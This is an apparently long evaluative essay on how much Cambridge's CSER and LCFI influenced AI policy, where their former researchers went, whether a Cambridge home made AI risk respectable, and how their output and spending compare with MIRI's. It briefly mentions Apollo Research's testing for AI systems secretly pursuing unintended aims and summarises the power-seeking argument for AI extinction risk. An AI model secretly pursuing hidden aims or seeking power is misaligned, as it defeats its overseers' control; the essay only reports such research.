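Cambridge claimed "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a February 2020 document that proposed legal requirements for high-risk uses. CSER researchers had sent the Commission two submissions and held long discussions with its High-Level Expert Group, the advisers it had appointed in 2018.

The timing is consistent with CSER having influenced the White Paper, but Cambridge identified no passage in it that follows CSER's advice and no Commission official who found the advice useful. The expert group had already published its own guidelines in 2019. That summer Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president, so the decision to act was hers. CSER may have improved some details, but nothing in the case study supports Cambridge's description of its influence as "significant".

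The centres' influence on the AI Act, the law that followed, is even harder to judge. The Commission received more than 1,200 responses to the White Paper and about 300 comments on its 2021 draft of the Act. Researchers from the Cambridge centres were among those who commented. That draft did not include the rules closest to CSER's concerns, which apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Member states and the European Parliament added these rules in 2022 and 2023, after lobbying by many groups, including the Future of Life Institute. ChatGPT's success then made such models difficult for legislators to ignore.

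In most of Cambridge's other international examples, researchers were consulted. Avin attended a policy conference on deterrence at Ditchley Park in 2018, and CSER researchers contributed to United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Cambridge did not identify any government decision that changed as a result.

Cambridge made a more specific claim about Finland, writing that CSER had inspired its government to commission a report on existential risk and diplomacy. Paying for a report is a policy decision, though a small one. But the supporting testimonial came from a professor of international relations, not from the ministry that paid, and an Oxford project led the work.

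There is better evidence that LCFI's 2017 conversation with the House of Lords AI committee influenced a recommendation than that either centre influenced the White Paper. The committee, however, could only advise the government.

### Bletchley and the AI Security Institute

Britain became one of the first countries to treat advanced AI as a possible catastrophic risk. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of highly capable AI that did not share human aims. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models. That November it held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers and benefits of AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models from leading companies. The government renamed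 it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

CSER's founders had wanted this sort of policy since 2012, and the 2021 statement shows that the idea had reached officials before the public took much interest. CSER and LCFI had spent years arguing for it, as had other British groups, including Oxford's institute, which Mordaunt named when she spoke about AI that summer, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It is unclear from the strategy's wording which of these groups persuaded the officials who wrote it.

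The causes of the summit are easier to see. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in the spring of 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed public warnings about AI. That May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two weeks later he announced the summit. He also wanted Britain to lead on a technology in which it could not match American or Chinese spending. The government would probably have held a summit even if the Cambridge centres had not existed, though it might have had fewer knowledgeable people to consult. Some of the centres' researchers later went to work for the government, which is a separate and perhaps larger contribution.

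The ratings in the table are for the centres' contribution to each outcome. They do not measure how much the outcome mattered.

| Case | Best evidence for the centres | Main rival causes | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary group | Proposal by a CSER affiliate and colleagues; secretariat's testimonial | Wider interest in future generations | Strong |
| Lord Bird's bill, which did not become law | Bird's testimonial; help with drafting | Welsh law of 2015; Bird's own campaign | Moderate |
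| Lords committee on risk | Rees proposed it | Covid-19; Rees's own standing | Strong for Rees, moderate for CSER |
| Promise to review the risk assessment | Official's letter to Hilton, a CSER affiliate | Covid-19; existing government plans | Moderate |
| Resilience Framework and changes to the risk register | Match on five-year assessments | Royal Academy of Engineering; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Covid-19 | Weak |
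| Resilience Action Plan | Similar calls for outside scrutiny | Covid-19 inquiry; change of government | Very weak |
| European White Paper and AI Act | Copies of advice | Commission's own advisers; von der Leyen's promise; many other lobbyists | Weak |
| Bletchley summit and AI Security Institute | Years of public argument | ChatGPT; AI companies; Sunak's priorities; other institutes | Very weak |

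## Where the centres' researchers went next

In May 2024 the British government announced grants for research on protecting people from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. CSER said that Shahar Avin would lead the programme on secondment to the AI Safety Institute, alongside the institute's research director, Christopher Summerfield. A research centre that employs people for a few years may affect AI policy mainly through their later jobs, and publication lists don't record this influence. But most former CSER staff whose later jobs are known went to universities, and few work on AI.

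### A count of CSER's former staff

In January 2025 CSER's team page named 29 alumni: 20 research associates, six research assistants, two executive directors and a programme manager. Public sources give later jobs for at least 13 of them. Twelve are listed in *Contributors*, the author notes to an Open Book Publishers collection of research on global risk, and the thirteenth, Jess Whittlestone, has a profile on her later employer's website. The table groups these 13 by where they went. Its last column adds seven people who were not on the alumni list because they worked at LCFI, were visitors or affiliates, or were still on CSER's staff.

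| Destination | CSER's 29 alumni | Seven others |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | None | Henry Shevlin |
| Government AI bodies | None | Shahar Avin (secondment) |
| AI policy, safety and forecasting organisations | 2: Matthijs Maas, Jess Whittlestone | Jaime Sevilla, Charlotte Stix |
| Universities | 8: Adrian Currie, Luke Kemp, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ellen Quigley, Catherine Rhodes, Asaf Tzachor, Julius Weitzdörfer, Bonnie Wintle | Haydn Belfield, Carla Zoe Cremer |
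| Other risk work | 2: Natalie Jones, Clarissa Rios Rojas | None |
| Other fields | 1: Catherine Richards | Amritha Jayanti |
| Unknown | 16 | None |

The people in the last column were chosen because their later work is well known or easy to trace, so they don't show what a typical career looks like.

Of the eight alumni at universities, only Ó hÉigeartaigh, who never left Cambridge, has a post that is clearly about AI. Several others hold posts in older disciplines. Weitzdörfer is a professor of Japanese studies and East Asian law in Germany, Wintle works in a school of agriculture and ecosystem sciences in Melbourne, and Currie teaches at Exeter in a department of sociology, philosophy and anthropology. Quigley advises Cambridge's chief financial officer on responsible investment. Outside the universities, Rios Rojas works for the United Nations on disarmament, Jones advises a non-profit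 on sustainable development, and Richards is a consultant at McKinsey. A donor who had paid for AI safety would count few of these outcomes as successes, although a university would be happy with most of them.

On this evidence, three of the 29 alumni hold AI posts: Maas, Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The careers of 16 others are unknown. If all 16 held AI posts too, the total would be 19, so the share is between 10 and 66 per cent. It is probably much closer to 10, because so much of CSER's research was on other subjects. The unknown group includes all six research assistants, who were the most junior people on the list and perhaps the most likely to change direction. People who gave up the subject are also less likely to appear in the author notes of a book about global risk.

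The available lists go out of date as well. In August 2026 the Centre for Science and Policy still listed Kemp and the AI researcher John Burden as CSER staff, more than a year and a half after CSER moved both to its alumni list. CSER's own list is now too short. Four people who were on its research staff in January 2025, including Belfield, are not on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's 2026 staff list. They may have left, or the Institute's list may be incomplete.

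The lack of information about researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) is a larger gap, since that centre received most of the money. LCFI wrote in a 2023 job advertisement that its staff had gone on to tenure and other positions at institutions including Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics and Oxford, but it named nobody. Doctoral students are also missing from this account. CSER has not yet admitted any of its own, and students who worked with its researchers belonged to other Cambridge departments.

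### Careers that began before Cambridge

Both centres chose people who already looked able, and some had decided to work on AI or existential risk before they applied. Their later success therefore partly reflects good recruitment. Comparing what each person could do before and after their time at Cambridge helps show what the centres added.

Belfield's parents gave him Rees's *Our Final Century* for Christmas in 2003. He told CSER that he had been fascinated by extreme risks for 13 years when he saw its advertisement for an academic project manager. By then he had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, several Labour MPs and the Global Priorities Project at Oxford. At Oxford, before he joined CSER, he co-wrote a report for the Finnish government on existential risk and diplomacy. This appears to be the report that Cambridge, in its REF case study, credits CSER with inspiring.

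Haydn Belfield joined CSER in January 2017. According to his University of Oxford profile, he has since produced more than 50 publications and advised the British, American and Singaporean governments. He is also writing an Oxford doctorate on what governments can learn about AI from the control of nuclear, biological and cyber weapons. CSER gave him time to become a specialist, which led to the paper on competition law that Larks called excellent. But he would probably have worked on existential risk elsewhere if CSER had turned him down.

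Before LCFI hired her, Stix oversaw €18 million of projects in the European Commission's robotics and AI unit and contributed to the European Union's AI strategy, according to *Charlotte Stix*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. At LCFI she was a research associate and policy officer on a project about how technologists and policymakers could work together. She is now chief governance officer of Apollo Research, which looks for signs that advanced AI systems are secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

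Her present job matters for AI safety. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes tests of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025, and advice to governments on the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, but the table groups it with safety organisations because it tests and monitors other developers' systems. LCFI probably deserves little credit for Stix's career, because she already knew how governments made AI policy, which is a large part of what a head of governance needs to know.

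Maas is harder to judge. He has a doctorate in law from Copenhagen and has worked in security think tanks and in diplomacy. At CSER he studied how military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe and how AI might change international law (CSER's *Matthijs Maas*). He is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and in 2025 Oxford University Press published his book on the global governance of AI (LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*). He learned law elsewhere, but CSER paid him to apply it to AI, and he still does that work.

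### People who changed direction

Whittlestone gives Cambridge a larger part in her own account, in CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021). She studied mathematics and philosophy, then took a doctorate in behavioural science on what it means to call people rational. During the doctorate she worked part-time for the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public policy. There she advised government departments on data science and machine learning, and noticed that officials were keen to use tools they did not fully understand. Already convinced that AI would have enormous effects, she applied when LCFI advertised a postdoctoral post in AI policy in early 2018.

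Jess Whittlestone went on to become deputy director of AI: Futures and Responsibility. By 2021 she was studying how AI could contribute to extreme risks without becoming superintelligent, and arguing that governments needed to monitor AI better because developers knew so much more about it than governments did. She then became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, according to its page *Dr Jess Whittlestone*. In September 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, TIME reported that she spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy.

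Whittlestone could already advise officials when she came to Cambridge, but several years of specialist work on AI risk there gave her a new subject to advise them on. The centres may also have given her useful contacts, since two of the think tank's leaders were CSER affiliates. She might have found another route into AI policy, because she was interested in it before she joined. But the vacancy appeared at the right moment, and her doctorate in behavioural science could just as easily have led her back to the Behavioural Insights Team.

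Shevlin changed subject even more. He wrote his doctoral thesis in New York on consciousness, perception and short-term memory, and taught college part-time for almost six years before joining LCFI in May 2017. *Henry Shevlin CV* (Shevlin, 2026) lists one academic publication from 2017 or earlier, on human memory, and many since on machine minds and people's relationships with AI. He also helped to found LCFI's master's courses and designed a module on AI safety and existential risk. He did have some earlier connection to the field, having shared a thesis prize from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2015.

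Google DeepMind hired him as its philosopher in May 2026 to work on machine consciousness, human relationships with AI, and society's readiness for AI as capable as people. He said the post would let him pursue the questions of his career with "the resources and urgency" of a leading AI company. He is still a director at LCFI, though NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* described that as a previous job. He continues to teach and do research there part-time, according to *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* in Varsity, Cambridge's student newspaper.

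DeepMind would have had little reason to hire Shevlin for this post in 2016. LCFI gave him nine years to build a reputation in the philosophy of AI, and in 2022 Google gave him $50,000 for research on language models and empathy. It is less clear how much the appointment will help AI safety. Machine consciousness is a separate question from machine safety, and a philosopher inside a company may have little say over what it builds.

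According to CSER's page *Shahar Avin*, Avin worked as a software engineer at a large company and at start-ups, and wrote his Cambridge doctorate on how governments should distribute money for research. In 2018 Larks doubted the value of CSER's work on research grants. But in 2024 the government needed someone to run a grant programme for AI safety, and Avin had studied both grants and AI.

He could not plausibly have got that government job straight after his doctorate. In between, CSER employed him while he helped to lead the Malicious Use report and work on making AI companies' claims checkable. Another institute could have given him the same opportunity. He has since returned to Cambridge as an assistant research professor.

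### Visitors and affiliates

Epoch AI, which collects data on how quickly AI is improving, lists Sevilla as its executive director in *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*. He had been a CSER research affiliate for about three years when he co-founded Epoch in 2022. Many people who argue about AI policy use Epoch's figures, so he would be a valuable success for CSER if it had trained him.

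Sevilla himself does not give Cambridge that role. In episode 37 (2024) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he traced the work to his frustration with how vaguely people discussed progress in AI. He and Pablo Villalobos, now a colleague at Epoch, started writing down facts about existing AI systems. CSER may have helped with contacts or an academic affiliation, but the idea and the labour seem to have been theirs. Sevilla has also written that he became more sceptical of the risks from AI as he learned more. Counting careers as a benefit to AI safety can therefore be misleading, because people can change their minds after they leave.

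Counting affiliates would easily lengthen a list of where CSER's researchers went. CSER had 26 affiliates in January 2025. One was Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and then moved to DeepMind. Another was Seth Baum, who leads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Larks had compared favourably with CSER. Crediting CSER with its affiliates' careers would mean crediting it with Baum's leadership of that institute.

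Short visits raise the same problem. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* from early 2020 describes what four visitors did the previous summer. One of them, Jayanti, wrote a report with Avin on lethal autonomous weapons and "secured a position" at Harvard's Belfer Center. CSER counted the job among the outputs of the visits. She later became deputy chief technology officer at the US Federal Trade Commission. Her summer in Cambridge may have strengthened her application to Harvard, but it cannot explain much of her career.

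A visit can still lead to useful work. Ross Gruetzemacher, another of the four, helped Avin develop his role-playing game about the future of AI and later wrote up its lessons with him. That is a good result for a visit of a few months, but it was a collaboration with a researcher who already had a career elsewhere.

Several organisations can also count the same person as someone they trained. Four could count Cremer, whose web page lists a visit to LCFI, an affiliation with CSER, a research scholarship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a winter at the Centre for the Governance of AI. She is now a doctoral student in Summerfield's laboratory at Oxford.

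### Whether they would have found other posts

Few organisations paid people to study severe risks from AI before 2020. Epoch began in 2022, and Apollo and the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Avin, Belfield, Shevlin and Whittlestone were all in Cambridge by the end of 2018. On the most favourable reading, the centres' salaries kept them in the field until governments, companies and new non-profits wanted their expertise. Some would otherwise have left for jobs with better prospects, leaving the new employers with fewer experienced people to choose from.

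Sceptics can reply that Cambridge was not the only employer. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hired people for much the same work, and Miles Brundage went from there to OpenAI. Larks noted in 2016 that CSER had struggled to find staff in its early years. If the field was short of suitable people as well as jobs, a committed candidate rejected by CSER had a fair chance of finding a post elsewhere, and anyone CSER hired was unavailable to other groups.

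The sceptical reading fits Belfield and Stix well, since both had relevant jobs before they came. It fits Whittlestone and Shevlin less well, because neither had specialised in AI risk and an institute looking for proven specialists might have passed them over. The posts probably added more to AI safety when they drew in people from other subjects than when they employed people who were already committed to it.

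A centre should not get credit for a former researcher's whole career, because someone else would have taken the job. Suppose a centre hires five people, and three of them later do important work on AI policy. If two of the next five on the shortlist did equally important work without the job, the posts added about one such career rather than three. Cambridge has the applicant records needed for this comparison but has not published one.

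## Whether a Cambridge home made AI risk respectable

The centres could also have helped AI safety by making the subject respectable, even if nobody they employed went on to work on it. That would mean some academics, funders or officials took AI risk seriously because it was studied at Cambridge, and would not otherwise have done so at that time.

From the start, CSER's founders wanted its Cambridge home to make AI risk respectable. When the University of Cambridge announced their plan, Price asked what better place there could be to give the subject "prominence and academic respectability". Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* quotes him as saying that people tended to regard the risk as "a flakey concern".

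Journalists can cover the idea of AI risk without believing it, and academics can accept it as a field of study while the people who build AI ignore it. Acceptance by AI researchers matters most to a donor like Larks, who expected no useful policy until leading researchers agreed there was a problem.

### Press attention

Cambridge's name got the idea into the news at once. The university published its announcement on 25 November 2012. Reports the next day included the Inquirer's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), which said Cambridge scholars thought the question deserved serious study, and Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012). Two months later, Price described his taxi ride with Tallinn in the New York Times.

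Price said he wanted to push the idea of AI risk forward "in the respectable scientific community". Respectable scientists got the idea reported, but much of the coverage was amused. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and explained the plot of the films. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) added "believe it or not". In the newspaper column *Robot uprising to be studied*, Hill found three of the centre's four dangers reasonable but wondered whether worrying about the fourth, evidently robots, was "mildly paranoid" or worse.

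Other journalists reacted as the founders had hoped. In *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, Whitehead saw the calibre of CSER's 26 advisers as a sign of how seriously people were taking the issue. She named Hawking, Dasgupta, the zoologist Robert May and the geneticist George Church, none of whom was an AI researcher. Their support showed that eminent people thought extreme risks worth studying, but it did not show that experts had examined the argument about AI and found it sound.

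### Academics and funders

AI risk already had a home at Oxford before CSER existed, because Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. Yet in 2012 Price still thought the subject got too little respect, which suggests that a place at a famous university was not enough to make it respectable.

Cambridge's contribution was probably Rees, who was eminent but not enthusiastic about futurism. Some writers expected a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence would make technological progress incomprehensibly fast. According to Burden et al., Rees placed two of these writers at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" in his 2003 book and compared their belief to the Christian idea of the Rapture. A sceptic like Rees who thinks a question deserves study is likely to persuade other sceptics more easily than a believer would.

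The Leverhulme Trust's 2015 grant for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence is the strongest evidence that an academic funder accepted the subject. The scheme was for universities, so a charity like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could not have won the grant. But Cambridge's name had not been enough to persuade the European Research Council, which turned down a 2013 bid by CSER's founders and the Oxford institute. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a widely signed open letter on AI came out between that bid and the Leverhulme award. The two bids had different subjects and judges, so comparing them proves little, but it does suggest that a Cambridge host helped more once other people had made the topic prominent.

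One donor, Carl Feinberg, funded an endowed professorship in global catastrophic risk. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* reports that he came to CSER through his deep respect for Rees, and in the university's *An investment in civilisation* he says he was glad "to nurture the discipline". This is close to what the claim describes, although both sources are the university's own fundraising pages. But Feinberg and Rees were friends, so Rees might have persuaded him from any university. Feinberg also says he had become increasingly worried about risks to civilisation, and his professorship is not specifically about AI.

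Academic journals provide less evidence. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Huw Price* lists his 2021 editorial for "Decision theory and the future of AI", in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. The journal's editors evidently thought the topic suited philosophers, but decision theory was respectable long before anyone applied it to AI safety.

The new degrees are the most formal acceptance a university can give. The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a master's course, took its first students in October 2025. The University of Cambridge's 2024 job advertisement *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* called it the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies and said it would "credential new cohorts of researchers and practitioners". Cambridge is now taking applications for a PhD with the same title, and tells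 applicants they will leave with a formal qualification in a rapidly expanding area. Someone who wanted to work on these risks in 2012 had no such qualification to show an employer.

AI is only one part of the course, alongside geopolitics and nuclear risks, pandemics and health security, and disaster risk studies (University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*, 2026). The degree's title doesn't include the words "existential risk", and the University of Cambridge now calls the subject "global risk studies". When CSER looked for academics elsewhere in Cambridge to supervise students, it described the teaching partly in terms of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, with sessions on gender, inequality and health (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*). CSER seems to have brought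 AI risk into the curriculum by making it part of a broader and more familiar subject. The degree began three years after ChatGPT was released, so it is better evidence that AI risk had become respectable than of why it had.

### AI researchers

Zoubin Ghahramani, LCFI's deputy director, was the most important machine-learning researcher to join the Cambridge effort. In the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016), he justified the centre by pointing to progress in his own field. He said machines were approaching human ability at recognising images, translating and driving, and people needed to understand where this was leading, but he did not mention catastrophe. Having philosophers and machine-learning researchers at the same university probably made him easier to recruit, but his reasons for the centre would have applied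 equally anywhere else. He became Uber's chief scientist in 2017, which must have limited his part in the centre.

Stuart Russell, who led LCFI's Berkeley spoke, had co-written the standard AI textbook and was already warning about the technology in public, so LCFI gained more standing from him than he did from LCFI.

AI safety had also reached the field's main meetings before LCFI opened. When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the Leverhulme grant in December 2015, he mentioned that AI safety researchers were organising a symposium the following week at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the largest in machine learning.

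The best measurements of the change come from surveys. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Katja Grace and others at the Oxford institute began a project to collect experts' views on AI. Grace and her colleagues have since run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, repeating many of the same questions.

| Survey | Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | Median estimate of the chance that advanced AI turns out extremely badly, for example through human extinction |
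|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | 5% |
| Summer 2022 | 69% | 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 70% | 5% |

Researchers became much more willing to support safety work without becoming more pessimistic, as we would expect if AI risk had become more respectable. Almost all of the change came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But fewer than a quarter of the people invited took part, and the surveys defined safety research broadly enough to cover much more than extinction. The surveys also included no question about why anyone's views had changed, so we can't use them to separate Cambridge's influence from other influences between 2016 and 2022.

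### Rival causes and their dates

| Date | Event | Part played by the Cambridge centres |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Cambridge announces CSER | Their own work |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | None known |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter | CSER helped to organise the conference |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme grant | Developed and led the bid |
| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | None |
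| From November 2022 | ChatGPT and the rapid progress that followed | None |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably did the most to change opinion in the middle of the decade. Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and that Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Burden et al. date the modern era of the field from shortly after the book. They attribute the arrival of talent and money to the attention the book received and to the success of deep learning, the use of large neural networks that took off in 2012. Their explanation does not include the founding of CSER, although they were writing from Cambridge and had an obvious reason to mention it.

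The Puerto Rico conference brought AI researchers together with people worried about the long term, and the letter gave researchers something moderate to sign. Musk gave $10 million for research grants the same month. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, later turned the worry into problems that engineers could work on with existing methods. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that would be faster than going round it. A machine-learning researcher could start an experiment on that without having an opinion about superintelligence.

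Eminent scientists agreed to advise CSER in 2012, before Bostrom's book and the letter appeared, so neither can explain their decision. Their agreement is the best evidence that a Cambridge home made a difference, but it committed them to little on AI risk, since the centre also planned to study pandemics and climate change.

The dates are much less helpful after 2014, because the book, the letter and the Leverhulme award came within about eighteen months of one another, and the same people were involved in several of them. Bostrom, for example, wrote the book and led an LCFI spoke. A funder or official who changed their mind in 2016 could have been persuaded by any or all of these. Testimony from such people about what persuaded them would be better evidence. Mordaunt's mention of the Oxford institute in 2021 suggests that officials valued a famous university, but not that it had to be Cambridge.

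Price (2023) observed in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that discussion of AI risk had reached the White House and Downing Street by 2023. ChatGPT would very probably have drawn their attention to it even if neither centre had existed, so Cambridge could at most have brought acceptance forward by a few years in some circles.

### Whether prestige protected weak arguments

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called stories about existential risk from AI "fearmongering narratives" and asked for attention to present harms instead. A week later the Washington Post described how elite universities had become fixated on an AI apocalypse, and quoted critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". On this view, the prestige of Cambridge and Oxford gave speculation the authority of science and drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming.

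*Nature*'s editorial is also evidence against the claim that Cambridge had made the subject respectable, because the journal's editors still dismissed the subject almost eleven years after CSER's launch.

Price and Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, replied in a letter that *Nature* printed in October 2023, and Price followed it with a longer essay. He argued that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compared AI with commercial flying, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price called that rate a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. He concluded that anyone who dismisses the worry must be extremely confident that it is wrong, and he thought *Nature*'s editors could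 not possibly have the expertise to be that sure. He also saw no need to choose between present and future harms, since good regulation has to deal with both.

The principle is a good reason to fund some research, but it answers only part of the objection. If people need very little evidence to take a risk seriously, the reputation of whoever raises it matters more. Price himself relied on reputation when he pointed out that Russell had given the BBC's Reith Lectures, which he described as "a long way from the fringes". He acknowledged that there were major figures on both sides.

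A better reply is that universities also expose arguments to criticism. Burden et al. examined each premise of the classic argument that AI could cause human extinction. One premise is that almost any goal would lead a very capable system to seek power and resources, so a system built by people probably would too. They report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane have at least one window open, but engineers design aeroplanes to fly with them all closed. Developers might likewise choose AI systems that do not seek power. Burden et al. concluded that the argument was still plausible, and cited an estimate of about 5 per cent for the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. They were sympathetic to the conclusion they were testing, and many of the objections came from outside Cambridge. Still, their chapter shows readers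 where the argument is weak.

CSER has since added this kind of criticism to its teaching. The University of Cambridge says the MPhil covers the "pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in research on extreme risks and the difficulty of doing such research rigorously.

### The costs of a university home

Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that he was too junior at Cambridge, nowhere near being a professor, to direct CSER as Bostrom directed the Oxford institute. A board of senior professors was already in place, most of them from outside the field and with quite different views from his. Eminent supporters expect a say in what they support, so the breadth that Larks complained about resulted partly from seeking the respectability that Price wanted.

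Hiring was also slow. CSER waited a long time for its first researchers, mainly because it lacked money. LCFI had its money in December 2015 but still expected most research posts to begin sixteen months later, in April 2017. A small charity could have hired people within weeks, though perhaps not people who wanted an academic career.

Many of the jobs are also temporary. In 2024 CSER sought two assistant professors to lead its master's course, with funding for four years. In 2026 the University of Cambridge offered a further post, initially for three years, and in July of that year CSER advertised for a teaching associate for three years, at a salary of £35,608 to £46,049. Charities that depend on grants also offer short contracts, so the university is not the only cause. But university pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for the same people.

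The university also helps with fundraising. Feinberg first talked to Connelly and Rees, then to Cambridge in America, which raises money for the university in the United States. This probably took longer than giving to a charity, but it allowed him to endow a professorship, and few donors would trust a young charity to survive long enough to maintain one. Income from the invested gift pays the professor's salary, so the post should outlast any of the centres' grants.

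A host university can withdraw its support, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. It had willing donors. During the pandemic, one offered to pay for the expansion of a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, but according to Ough, the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept. Staff once counted 308 emails for a single small grant.

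The institute was partly to blame. *What we did well*, an extract from its final report, records that it had given little weight to credentials and mainstream acceptance. The institute cared about ideas that might improve the world, while the faculty cared about papers in prestigious journals. The institute also outgrew the faculty that housed it. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, comparing Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the institute before he moved to Cambridge, thought that being uncooperative over minor rules had done it serious harm. He recalled that in his time a monthly meeting with the faculty's head administrator had solved most of the problems.

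CSER and LCFI sought the acceptance that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did without, and they have outlived it. But Cambridge could still freeze their hiring or fundraising, as Oxford did to the institute, and neither centre could easily leave and keep the university's name, which attracts donors and students.

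## Comparing AI safety yield with alignment-focused organisations

A donor who cared only about making AI safe could have funded a group outside the universities. When Tallinn helped to found CSER in 2012, the Californian group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had existed for twelve years, and he already knew its founder. A donor choosing between them would want to compare their AI safety yield, meaning the useful results, people and decisions each produced relative to its cost. There is no agreed unit for any of these, so most attempts at comparison have counted papers.

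### Papers and citations

The most thorough count for the centres' early years is the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, which two volunteers published at the end of 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The database's core is about 360 papers that 17 organisations, including CSER and LCFI, produced between 2016 and 2020. The compilers divided these into technical safety, which concerns how AI systems work and how to design them, and "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, strategy, governance and policy.

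The four largest contributors of technical papers were Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither the Cambridge centres nor MIRI were among them. But the Berkeley and Oxford groups were both partners in the Leverhulme grant, so some of that technical research counts towards the grant's output in this comparison. Tallinn had also donated to the Oxford institute and invested early in DeepMind.

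The 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020, although the number of meta safety papers did not fall. The compilers could not explain the drop and cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. They also called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". They wrote that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, not how important it is.

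Another problem is that the compilers split each joint paper and its citations equally between the organisations that had worked on it. CSER would therefore get as much credit for the Malicious Use report as the Oxford institute, which supplied seven authors to CSER's four. Other researchers have cited that report hundreds of times, so it probably makes up a large part of CSER's total.

The compilers also left out any paper that somebody would probably have written even without concern about transformative AI. This makes sense for a donor who wants to know what safety funding produced, but it excludes most of LCFI's research on films, hiring software and present-day injustice. Work on the foundations of decision theory for very capable AI qualifies and counts as technical, so Liu and Price's papers on predicting your own choices could fall in the same category as experiments on neural networks.

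One AI researcher objected that the database favoured organisations with a reputation for safety. The database included a paper on making image recognition more reliable that had co-authors at DeepMind, but omitted another paper by the same first author from the same year that had four times as many citations. He thought that judging papers by their motive led the compilers to rely on an organisation's brand. One compiler replied that he was a layman working on a side project and could not judge which technical papers were notable. If the objection is right, CSER and LCFI benefited from this bias, but only relative to researchers who belonged to no such organisation.

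The main count also excludes blog posts. When the compilers included them, technical output rose between 2019 and 2020. Alignment researchers often publish on forums, whereas a Cambridge postdoc who wants an academic career needs journal articles, so a count of papers probably overstates the Cambridge centres' output relative to that of alignment-focused organisations.

### What the organisations spent

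Larks's reviews contain the most comparable figures on spending.

| Organisation | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | About £750,000 | $854,000 | $1.3 million |
| MIRI | About $1.9 million | About $7.5 million | Similar to 2020 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | No figure | $1.65 million | $1.25 million |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | About $117,000 | $300,000 | $415,000 |

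MIRI spent about $15 million in 2020 and 2021 combined, roughly what the entire Leverhulme grant was worth when the Trust awarded it. That grant had to fund groups at four universities for ten years. CSER spent about a seventh as much as MIRI in those two years, and only part of that went on AI.

MIRI also had much larger reserves. At the end of 2021 it held about $30 million in cash and pledges, partly from large cryptocurrency gifts, while CSER expected its grants to start running out in early 2022. A small donation would therefore have made a more immediate difference to CSER's work than to MIRI's, whatever the donor thought of CSER's research.

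### The cost of a paper in 2021

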